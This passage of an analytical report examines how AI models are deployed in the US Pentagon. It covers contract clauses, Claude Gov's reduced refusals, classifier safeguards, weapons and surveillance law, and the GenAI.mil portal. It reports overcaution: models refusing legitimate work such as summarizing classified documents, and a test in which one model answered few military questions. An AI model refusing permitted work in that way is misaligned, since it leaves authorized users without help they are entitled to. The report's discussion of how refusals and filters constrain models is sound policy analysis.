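Now an intelligence officer makes the same request on a Secret-level network, using a contractor's software that supplies the model with reports on each building. Whether this is allowed depends on the negotiated terms, and neither side has published the full terms for Claude. Anthropic's public policy bans software for targeting. But the two limits it insisted on in talks with the Pentagon, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, would not clearly cover a ranked list from which a person chooses. OpenAI's principles require "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate substantial parts of targeting. OpenAI would have to apply that scrutiny when it approves the system, because it may never learn of the request.

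A classifier, if the installation has one, may block an officer's request or flag it for whoever runs the platform. Otherwise the model responds according to its training. It may well refuse, because it cannot reliably tell an authorized officer from a civilian who claims to be one. The officer cannot appeal to the company for an exception on the spot, and retraining the model would take longer than a night.

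If the model produces the ranking, the record stays inside the network. An engineer with a security clearance may see it but might not be allowed to describe it to colleagues who lack one. If the company found out and objected, it could complain, end the contract or hold back the next version, but the strike might already be over.

The public user therefore has to get past several barriers that the company controls day to day. For the officer, the main technical barriers are the model's training before delivery and any filter that came with it.

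### Claude Gov

A model's ordinary refusals can hinder classified work even when a request has nothing to do with violence. A public model may treat a document marked Secret as a leak and decline to summarize it, even for an analyst whose job is to read such documents. Anthropic's Claude Gov models partly address this problem. In its June 2025 announcement, Anthropic said that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and that they were better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, using languages important to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data.

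In the announcement, Anthropic did not say how much less the models refuse, or whether the change extends to requests about weapons and targets. It described the change only in terms of the kind of material a user supplies, so a model that summarizes a secret report could still refuse to rank targets from it. Anthropic also said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gave no results.

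The Secret-level accreditation of Palantir's platform did not establish whether Claude could be used at higher classification levels. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that Claude Gov could operate in top-secret settings (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

thezvi gives more detail on the safeguards. Claude Gov still refused some requests, and it ran with outside classifiers that could block a request or flag it for later analysis. It was not a "helpful only" model, the industry's term for one without refusal training. According to the same account, nobody had complained by early March 2026 that it had refused something it should have done. That is hard to check from outside, but if it is right, the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was over what the contract said and not over how the model behaved.

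OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) stated that other laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no company and offered no evidence, and OpenAI was defending a deal it had reached with the Pentagon the day before. Anthropic's own description of Claude Gov fits "reduced", but "removed" is wrong if thezvi is right about the classifiers and remaining refusals.

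### Why a rule and a refusal are different concessions

Even if a company drops a written usage rule, its model may still refuse to do what the rule prohibited. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil in February 2026 but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. If that version behaved like GPT-5.2 in the veterans' test, a soldier with full contractual permission would have got answers to about one in 24 of their questions. This helps to explain why the Pentagon also wanted models with "minimal refusal rates", in the disputed wording of an OpenAI contract paper.

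Anthropic made the opposite concession with Claude Gov. It made the model refuse less often but kept the contractual limits on how the government could use it. According to Albergotti, Google and xAI went furthest, accepting the "all lawful use" clause and also removing some restrictions from the models themselves.

Removing a refusal from a model is harder to reverse than dropping a rule from a contract. Lawyers can restore a rule in the next contract if the customer agrees, but restoring a refusal on a classified network means delivering another version of the model and waiting for approval while the more compliant version stays in use. The removal is also harder to detect, because a court can read a contract but people learn what a model refuses only by testing it. Judges Katsas and Neomi Rao raised the Pentagon's concern that Claude is opaque in this way, which Axios noted is true of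 AI models in general.

A usage rule can also be more exact than a trained refusal. For example, it can allow targeting by an authorized command and forbid it for everyone else. A refusal trained into a public model applies to nearly everyone who asks, so it blocks some legitimate military questions along with the dangerous ones. But it works even when nobody monitors how the model is used, whereas a rule on an isolated network depends on the customer's good faith.

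A company that gives up its usage restrictions may also weaken its model's refusals. thezvi reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the wording because they believed that a supplier who agreed to all lawful use might break the contract by deliberately building a model or filter to refuse lawful requests. thezvi does not vouch for that reading. OpenAI evidently rejected it, since it signed a contract for "all lawful purposes" and said that it kept full control over its safeguards.

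## What does "any lawful use" permit?

An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon use a company's model for anything the law allows, and removes the company's contractual right to object. It gives the Pentagon no new legal powers. The remaining limits come from the Constitution, treaties, statutes and the government's own policies. Only the policies cover autonomous weapons or purchased data in any detail, and the executive branch can rewrite them without congressional approval.

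### The memo of 9 January 2026

Hegseth gave the order in an AI strategy memo to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to "incorporate standard 'any lawful use' language into any DoW contract" for AI services. The order does not distinguish between classified and unclassified work, or between office chatbots and software for weapons.

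Both sentences come from a passage on "responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth also rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses" in that passage. He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and told it to align all existing AI policy with the memo.

The Pentagon used to define "responsible AI" differently. Under ethical principles it adopted in February 2020, staff remain responsible for what AI systems do, take deliberate steps to reduce bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the memo does not mention ethical use. But Hegseth did not repeal the principles, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still incorporates them.

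The 180 days ran out on 8 July 2026, and it is unclear how many contracts contained the clause by then. As of February, the Pentagon had not released the standard wording, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted terms of this kind, and Anthropic had refused them. The order covers every contract for AI services, not just those with these four companies. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, warned of tension with ordinary acceptable-use policies and with promises suppliers have made to other customers.

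The type of contract also affects which uses are permitted. Under other transaction agreements like the July 2025 awards, Lawfare explained, "the guardrails are whatever the parties negotiate", within the limits of federal law. If the parties replace a usage policy with "any lawful use", no standard clause on permitted uses applies in its place.

The General Services Administration, a civilian agency that negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed its own mandatory clause, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, it would apply both to AI that a company supplies and to AI that a contractor uses in its work. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the draft would also require suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. The agency took comments until 20 March. It is unclear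 whether it adopted the clause, and with what wording.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump extended part of Hegseth's approach to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The memorandum does not use the phrase "any lawful use". Under its terms, a supplier that has already given up its right to object to a use would also lose the practical means of stopping it.

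### Who decides what is lawful

A use can break Pentagon policy and still be lawful. According to Inside Government Contracts, the Pentagon's view is that companies' usage policies should impose no limits "beyond those imposed by statute". A company that wants a Pentagon policy to limit how its model is used has to write that policy into the contract, as OpenAI did by citing the weapons directive.

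Pentagon lawyers usually make the first judgment about whether a use is lawful. The Justice Department can overrule them with an opinion that binds the executive branch. Courts rarely rule on the question. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a suit over an American missile strike on a Sudanese factory because it considered the decision to strike a political question. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance statute because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Someone whose profile is stored on a classified network would have similar trouble proving that it exists.

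So how much even a binding law limits the Pentagon depends mainly on how government lawyers interpret it. But officials who dislike a statute have to find an interpretation that gets around it, because they can't change it themselves as they can a policy.

| Rule | Kind of rule | Who in the executive branch can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Constitution | No one |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Statute | No one |
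| War Crimes Act | Statute | No one |
| Executive Order 12333 | Presidential order | The president |
| Manual 5240.01, on intelligence activities | Pentagon policy | The defense secretary, with the attorney general's approval |
| Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | Pentagon policy | The defense secretary or deputy secretary |

### What the law says about weapons

The law of armed conflict binds American forces whatever software they use. An attacker must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property. An attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage, and commanders must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. These rules come partly from treaties, such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and partly from custom. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol that spells out many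 of them, but it accepts much of their substance as customary law.

No treaty that binds the United States bans autonomous weapons as such. The Pentagon's law of war manual holds that the legal duties fall on people and that a weapon does not have to make legal judgments, so a commander cannot pass the duty to a model. But criminal liability is much narrower than the duty. The War Crimes Act covers grave offenses such as murdering civilians, but its provisions on intentional killing and injury exclude collateral damage and deaths incidental to a lawful attack. An officer who honestly relies on a model's mistaken identification has probably not committed a war crime.

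The more specific rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and, as far as the public record clearly shows, last rewrote it in January 2023. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

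The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

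The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. It also noticed that the Pentagon had changed "shall" to "will" throughout this requirement, which an official attributed to the department's style guide. Liang (2026) found in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase still lacked a clear definition in the summer of 2026.

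The directive does not require a human operator to always be in the loop. It sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that choose and attack targets with no operator involved after activation. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop".

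Most autonomous weapons need special approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. A second review takes place before the military fields the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

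The reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop its attack or ask an operator. The reviewers also check the weapon's testing, its legal review, and the risk it poses to people and objects that are not targets. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as an operator-supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship.

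It is hard to tell how demanding these reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have been through them.

Defense One took the "any lawful use" order to mean that AI would have to meet only the general legal standard for force, not the special standard for autonomy. It added that Hegseth had not rescinded the special standard, and that commanders might be confused about which one applied. Some of that confusion clears up because the two documents cover different relationships. The clause stops a company from objecting to a use, while the directive governs how Pentagon staff develop and use weapons. A program office that signs an "any lawful use" contract still has to send an autonomous weapon to the reviewers.

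Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report changes to the rules, without writing the rules into law. The defense act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2026 added a requirement to report waivers, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. Neither provision requires the Pentagon to keep the human-judgment rule, but a bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would.

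### Case one: a model selects targets for an armed drone

Suppose an armed drone is circling a valley in wartime, and a language model is interpreting its video with image-recognition software. The rules that apply depend on what the operator tells the model to do.

In the simplest arrangement, the model marks and ranks vehicles it classifies as enemy tanks, and the operator picks one to hit. This is a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive expressly allows software to find, track, identify and prioritize targets as long as the operator decides which ones to select. The weapon needs testing and an ordinary legal review, but not approval from the three senior officials.

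The operator could instead order an attack on a particular column of tanks and leave the sequence and timing of the shots to the software. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous, because the directive counts a particular formation as a "specific target group" that a person can select as a whole.

Now the operator orders the drone to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in the valley. The directive does not count a type of tank as a specific target group, so the software is selecting the targets and the weapon is autonomous. It remains autonomous even if the operator watches the video and can call off an attack. Both senior reviews apply, and the exemptions for defensive systems do not, because the drone is attacking.

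This third arrangement is the least common today. In *Defining Autonomy*, published after NSPM-11, the Washington research institute CSIS judged that no country had yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia had come closest.

Under the first arrangement, if the model proposes 80 targets in an hour and the operator approves them all, each decision takes 45 seconds on average. The weapon still fits the definition of semi-autonomous, and the directive sets no minimum decision time or maximum error rate. It requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting its objectives, and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. The law of armed conflict still requires feasible precautions, and 45 seconds may be too short to check whether a truck is carrying soldiers or farm workers. Whether it is too short depends on the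 circumstances, and the commander's own side would normally judge that.

Where the model runs also matters. If it runs on a server at headquarters and sends staff a list of targets, the Pentagon could treat it as a planning tool. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", along with unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, argue that this misplaces the danger. They point out that the directive's definition depends on who selects the target, yet people still apply it to the drone or missile that delivers the force. They want it to cover any software that can select and engage targets without an operator. Their proposal would close a gap where software passes its choices directly to a weapon. It would do less about a headquarters model whose target list a person approves, since that person would still count as the one selecting.

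In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers updating the existing categories. The disagreement also matters for contracts, because a company that accepts a ban on "autonomous weapons" may define the term much more broadly or narrowly than the Pentagon does.

Defense officials could loosen these rules without congressional approval. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who conduct it. The waiver does not cover the human-judgment rule or the separate legal review each military service must carry out. The defense secretary could go further and rewrite the directive, as long as the committees received notice.

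Hegseth's January memo may have created another way to waive the weapons reviews. It set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the Pentagon's research chief, with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The memo lists testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, so its wording is broad enough to cover those reviews. But the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive them, and the memo does not settle which would prevail. Hegseth also wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which suggests he would want the board to grant waivers readily.

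None of these officials can repeal the War Crimes Act or release a commander from the duty to spare civilians. That duty would apply to the drone even without the directive, but senior officials would no longer be required to examine an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it.

### What the law says about surveillance

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the government generally needs a warrant to search a person's home or read private messages. Courts had long held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a company. The Supreme Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations from his carriers without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining at least seven days of such records was a search, because they reveal so much about a person's life. The Court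 did not decide how the ruling applies to national security.

FISA, passed in 1978, governs spying inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The government generally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone there, and an official who deliberately evades the statute can go to prison. FISA mainly covers intercepting communications, searching property and compelling companies to hand over records. It has no general rule for data that a company is willing to sell.

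Much other intelligence work falls under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended. Under the order, intelligence agencies may collect information about Americans only in listed categories, which include publicly available information, and only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The procedures for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies are in Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016, which counts information as publicly available if the public can buy it.

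NSPM-11 adds little to this. It bars the national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so it does not restrict surveillance that is authorized and lawful, whatever its scale. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document "pays lip service" to civil liberties. That is harsh, since the memorandum also makes commanders accountable for privacy obligations, but it creates no new ones.

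### Case two: an agency profiles Americans from purchased location records

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys six months of phone location records for an American city from a data broker, which gets them from weather apps and games. The records don't include names, but a phone's overnight location usually reveals its owner's address. The agency uses an AI model to match each phone to a person and write a profile of where that person works, worships, sees a doctor and attends political meetings.

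The first legal question is whether the purchase itself is lawful. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchases for intelligence purposes. The agency said it kept American data separate, that staff needed special permission to search that data, and that it had granted this permission five times in two and a half years.

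The government argues that *Carpenter* concerned records the FBI forced a carrier to produce, whereas anyone with enough money can buy a broker's data. Critics answer that the Court relied on how revealing the records were, and that six months of app data can reveal as much. They also doubt that someone who taps "allow" in a weather app has agreed to share data with the military. The critics have the stronger argument about privacy, but *Carpenter* did not decide whether buying data is a search.

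FISA probably does not apply, because the agency does not intercept communications or compel anyone to hand over records. The Stored Communications Act bars phone companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover brokers that provide no communications service. The agency can therefore buy from a broker records that a phone company could not lawfully volunteer.

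The remaining limits are in the executive order and the manual. The agency must reasonably believe that it needs the information for an authorized intelligence mission. If a purchase includes a large volume of sensitive information about Americans, a senior official must consider whether the purchase is justified. The manual also forbids collecting information solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. That ban is narrow because it doesn't cover collection that has a second purpose, such as looking for foreign spies at a protest.

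A model makes the most difference in the second step, building the profiles. An analyst might need a day to reconstruct one person's routine, so an agency would do it for a few suspects, whereas a model can do it for a whole city. None of the main surveillance laws requires separate approval for this step. Some courts have considered later searches of stored data separately from its collection. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court reasoned that searching a database of communications collected under FISA could raise its own Fourth Amendment question. A court would have to extend that reasoning to apply it to purchased location data.

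The manual comes closer to addressing the problem by requiring staff to tailor their searches, as far as practicable, to avoid returning irrelevant information about Americans. Profiling everyone in a city is hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the Pentagon wrote the requirement for people typing queries, and an official could argue that the model processes all the records while analysts see only the profiles it flags.

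The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the result by generally forbidding federal agencies to keep records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights. Notes on someone's mosque or political meetings would probably qualify. The act has exceptions, including one for authorized law enforcement activities, and people can rarely sue over a file they do not know exists. Still, it is the clearest barrier in this case that no official can waive by changing a policy.

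A company's usage policy, such as Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent, would once have been another barrier. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the company could not rely on such a policy and would have to show that the profiling was illegal.

The president could change the executive order without Congress, and perhaps without telling the public. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president may depart from an executive order without formally amending it. The defense secretary and the attorney general could together relax the manual's rules, for example by dropping the instruction to tailor searches.

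Policies of this kind have already changed during the dispute. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework that barred national security agencies from using AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights. The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which Trump rescinded in NSPM-11 together with its "associated guidance". This apparently ended the explicit ban, though the constitutional rights themselves are unaffected.

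## What did OpenAI agree to for the Pentagon's three million staff?

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, and accepted that staff could use it for anything lawful. Staff did not get access until 31 August. OpenAI apparently kept the safeguards that make the model refuse some requests. Contract papers that came to light in September show the Pentagon had also asked for models that would rarely refuse, although both sides deny that OpenAI agreed to supply them.

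### The portal

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. More models were to follow, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Emil Michael promised that day that 3 million employees, troops and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week (DefenseScoop, 2025). Hegseth told staff in a memo that they could use the portal for tasks such as writing documents and research, and could enter controlled unclassified information (Arroyo, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, 2025). He told them to start immediately and said that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day."

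Many staff had already used NIPRGPT, an experimental Air Force chatbot that had 700,000 users by the time it closed in December to make way for GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army kept CamoGPT for research and testing, so the magazine overstated when it called GenAI.mil the only approved AI platform. But by 2 February 2026 five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main platform, DefenseScoop reported. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security.

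The same report put the number of unique users at 1.1 million. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put it at almost 1.7 million at the start of July. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still gave 1.7 million on 1 September, out of a workforce of 3 million. So growth had nearly stopped before the new models arrived, unless the Pentagon was repeating an old number.

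A unique user is normally anyone who has logged in at least once, so these totals do not show how many people rely on the portal. Almost nine months after Hegseth told everyone to log in, about 43% of the workforce had not. In June, The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described the 1.5 million as daily users. That is probably a mistake, because it would mean that nearly everyone who had ever tried the portal used it every day.

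Michael said that people mostly used the portal for office work such as job descriptions, meeting notes and budgets. In his most impressive example, a type of report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time now took five. It is unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft, and The Next Web pointed out that the Pentagon has not published error rates for the portal.

Some of the work is closer to military operations. In April the Pentagon disclosed that staff had built more than 100,000 semi-autonomous agents with a Gemini tool in under five weeks. Staff used the agents to draft after-action reports, analyze operational data and review images.

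### The deal of 9 February

OpenAI and the Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would be added to the GenAI.mil portal. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) listed tasks such as summarizing policy documents, drafting contracting materials and preparing compliance checklists, along with the vaguer "planning" and "mission support". The Department of War promised the models to all 3 million staff in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

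People briefed on the matter told Semafor's Albergotti that OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment. Some employees supported it because they did not want to leave the military market to Grok. The main difficulty was the Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful uses."

Accounts of what OpenAI gave up differ:

| Account | Limits on what staff may do | The model they get |
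|---|---|---|
| Jeans and Seetharaman, for Reuters | OpenAI agreed to remove many of its typical user restrictions | Some safeguards remain |
| Albergotti, for Semafor | OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" and could impose no restrictions of its own | The same ChatGPT that civilians use, which could still refuse some prompts |
| OpenAI | The product supports "all lawful uses" | A "custom version" with safeguards in both the model and the platform |

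The Reuters and Semafor accounts are consistent if the restrictions OpenAI removed were rules in its usage policy and the safeguards it kept were technical. But they differ on how many rules OpenAI gave up: "many" according to Reuters, all according to Semafor. OpenAI's use of the phrase "all lawful uses" supports Semafor's version.

OpenAI's "custom version" and Semafor's "same ChatGPT" can both be right if OpenAI customized the system around the model and left the model's behavior alone. The company's announcement suggests this, since the custom features it describes are mostly about security. The product runs in a government cloud, and OpenAI does not use the data to train its public or commercial models. This mattered to the Pentagon because its IT officials had worried early on that commercial chatbots would store users' prompts and learn from them, according to Breaking Defense (2026).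 A defense official similarly said in August that controlled information "cannot be on a commercial model" and needs a separate environment (Nextgov, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

OpenAI may also have changed the model's behavior. It wrote that safeguards in the model and the platform promote reliability while "supporting all lawful uses". Read literally, this means the model should not refuse lawful requests, but GPT-5.2 apparently did in the Army veterans' test. Either OpenAI meant only that its terms would not forbid lawful uses, or it loosened the model more than Semafor's sources knew.

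The first explanation is more likely. OpenAI was offering ChatGPT for paperwork, and an ordinary chatbot rarely refuses to summarize a policy or write a checklist. OpenAI could therefore accept the Pentagon's wording without changing the model much, and most staff would never notice if ChatGPT refused some uses the contract allowed. Such refusals would matter far more on classified networks, for which OpenAI signed a separate agreement on 27 February.

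### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published evidence that the Pentagon had also asked OpenAI to change its models. The evidence came from an updated version of OpenAI's July 2025 prototype contract, labeled "P00003". Under one of its tasks, the company was to test and improve what the contract called "Mission Models" for use on national security problems. The contract defined mission models as models that OpenAI builds for national security work and that "have minimal refusal rates". The legible text gives no examples of these problems or of the requests that the models should stop refusing.

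The Intercept found the request in two documents. A third document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, indicates that the company accepted an expanded P00003 that day. Whether it accepted the requested wording is disputed.

The Intercept had good reason to think it had received the signed contract. Its freedom-of-information request asked only for final contract documents and excluded drafts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit then confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

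Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which runs GenAI.mil, suggested the paper might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was or why officials had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped answering. Days later the Justice Department lawyer said the paper "was not the final version" and that the Pentagon would share the "correct document" later. No report of its release had appeared by early December 2026.

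OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's. Nate Evans, a company spokesperson, said that OpenAI "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon proposed the phrase and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, speaking for the Pentagon, said only that no "active" contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. That would be true even if OpenAI had accepted the phrase on 6 February and the two sides had later dropped it.

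The later contract update of 27 February, for classified networks, has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The work on mission models apparently continued, though the parties may have removed the refusal target or reworded it.

The 6 February signature is weaker evidence than it seems, because a draft and a final text could both carry the label P00003. OpenAI would also be taking a considerable risk by lying, since the lawsuit could still make the final text public. A mistaken release therefore seems somewhat more likely than a false denial. But the lawyer's first confirmation has never been properly explained, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave reporters the contract that would prove their account.

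Even a signed clause would not show that the chatbot on GenAI.mil refuses less than the public one. The phrase applies to "mission models" for national security problems, which is an odd description of a tool for memos and checklists. The Pentagon may have been buying both an office chatbot for everyone and more compliant models for specialists. The timing does suggest a link between the clause and GenAI.mil, because OpenAI signed on a Friday and announced the GenAI.mil deal the following Monday.

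It is also uncertain how compliant those models were meant to be. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". A model for choosing targets would need looser limits than ChatGPT has. But the phrase could also describe a model that accepts harmless requests it used to refuse, such as summarizing a document marked Secret, and keeps its other refusals.

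### ChatGPT Mil and Grok

Work on a version of ChatGPT that could handle controlled unclassified information began in February and took more than six months. In June an OpenAI official still expected it to launch in early July. A former defense official who had helped test models for the portal called the process "arduous", Nextgov reported. DISA has to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, and plan for the requests they are likely to make. While DISA builds this environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

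ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government both went live on the portal on 31 August 2026. Both are approved for IL5, the highest level for unclassified data. Air & Space Forces Magazine in February and The Next Web in June had wrongly reported that Grok was already there. The Pentagon had signed an agreement for Grok around the time the portal opened, but months passed without an announcement that it was available.

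The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil's main functions are chat, file handling, projects and custom GPTs, with more to come. A custom GPT is a version of the chatbot that a user sets up for a repeated task. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. Lopez reported for the Pentagon's news service, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, that Grok lets users choose between fast answers and slower reasoning, and save "playbooks" that colleagues can reuse. The Pentagon suggested using Grok to manage supply chains and to help purchasing staff with market research.

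These functions overlap a good deal, and officials presented the choice between models as an advantage in itself. One defense official told Nextgov they preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. An OpenAI official thought Northern Command, which defends North America, might use ChatGPT Mil to plan disaster relief with civilian agencies. Military logisticians could use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates.

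OpenAI and Pentagon officials also said, in background conversations, that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT was poorly suited to combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. The stated preference offers some reassurance, but it is not a contractual limit, and under an "all lawful uses" term the Pentagon could change its mind without asking the company. The technical obstacles also matter less at a headquarters planning an attack, which usually has a connection and access to computers even if a soldier under fire does not.

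Joe Larson, who leads OpenAI's government business, said the launch was "grounded in our national security principles" and mentioned safeguards and human judgment. He did not say how those principles apply where the company has accepted all lawful uses. The Pentagon did not say in its announcement how often ChatGPT Mil refuses requests, or whether it does so less often than the public version.

Claude was missing from the launch. In December 2025 the portal's menu had listed it as coming soon, next to ChatGPT and Grok.

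### What users complained about

The most detailed complaints come from the portal's first days, when Gemini was the only model. On 9 December staff saw a pop-up that said "I want YOU to use AI" and included a link. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, a senior Army official said people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Hegseth's memo and a video cleared that up, but staff still had no formal training and few rules beyond a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the portal until someone told him which tasks it was for.

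Opinions of the product varied. A senior Army official thought Gemini was among the best models the military had provided, possibly the best. A defense official said people were "furious" because the portal could do less than NIPRGPT, which it was replacing. An infantry corporal used the portal to draft standard operating procedures for his company and said it covered points he had not considered. A reservist asked it for 60-day training plans and got usable drafts, but they lacked military terminology and contained some "AI slop".

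The most serious technical complaint was about Gemini's sources. Earlier military chatbots drew on documents that a unit had chosen for itself. According to the same defense official, Gemini came with a store of saved web pages, switched on by default, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". That seems exaggerated, because Gemini reportedly marks passages taken from the web, and users can turn the feature off. But people who have never used a chatbot will not know to look for the setting, and Hegseth had just told all of them to start. Google told DefenseScoop that the portal uses retrieval-augmented generation and pointed to a document on how it selects sources, but did not answer the specific questions.

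Users also worried about privacy because they did not know who could read their prompts, or whether Google and the other companies would train commercial models on them. OpenAI answered the second question for its own product in February, but its announcement did not cover who inside the Pentagon could see soldiers' prompts. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that information put into the wrong system cannot simply be erased. An approved portal reduces that danger if it draws people away from public chatbots, which some troops had been using for the same paperwork.

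Most of the people who spoke to DefenseScoop did so anonymously and without permission, and they were too few to represent the workforce. One critic who gave his name, Tyler Saltsman, had a commercial interest because he founded EdgeRunner AI, the company behind the veterans' refusal test. But his warning that users paste too much sensitive context into a chatbot matches what several service members said independently.

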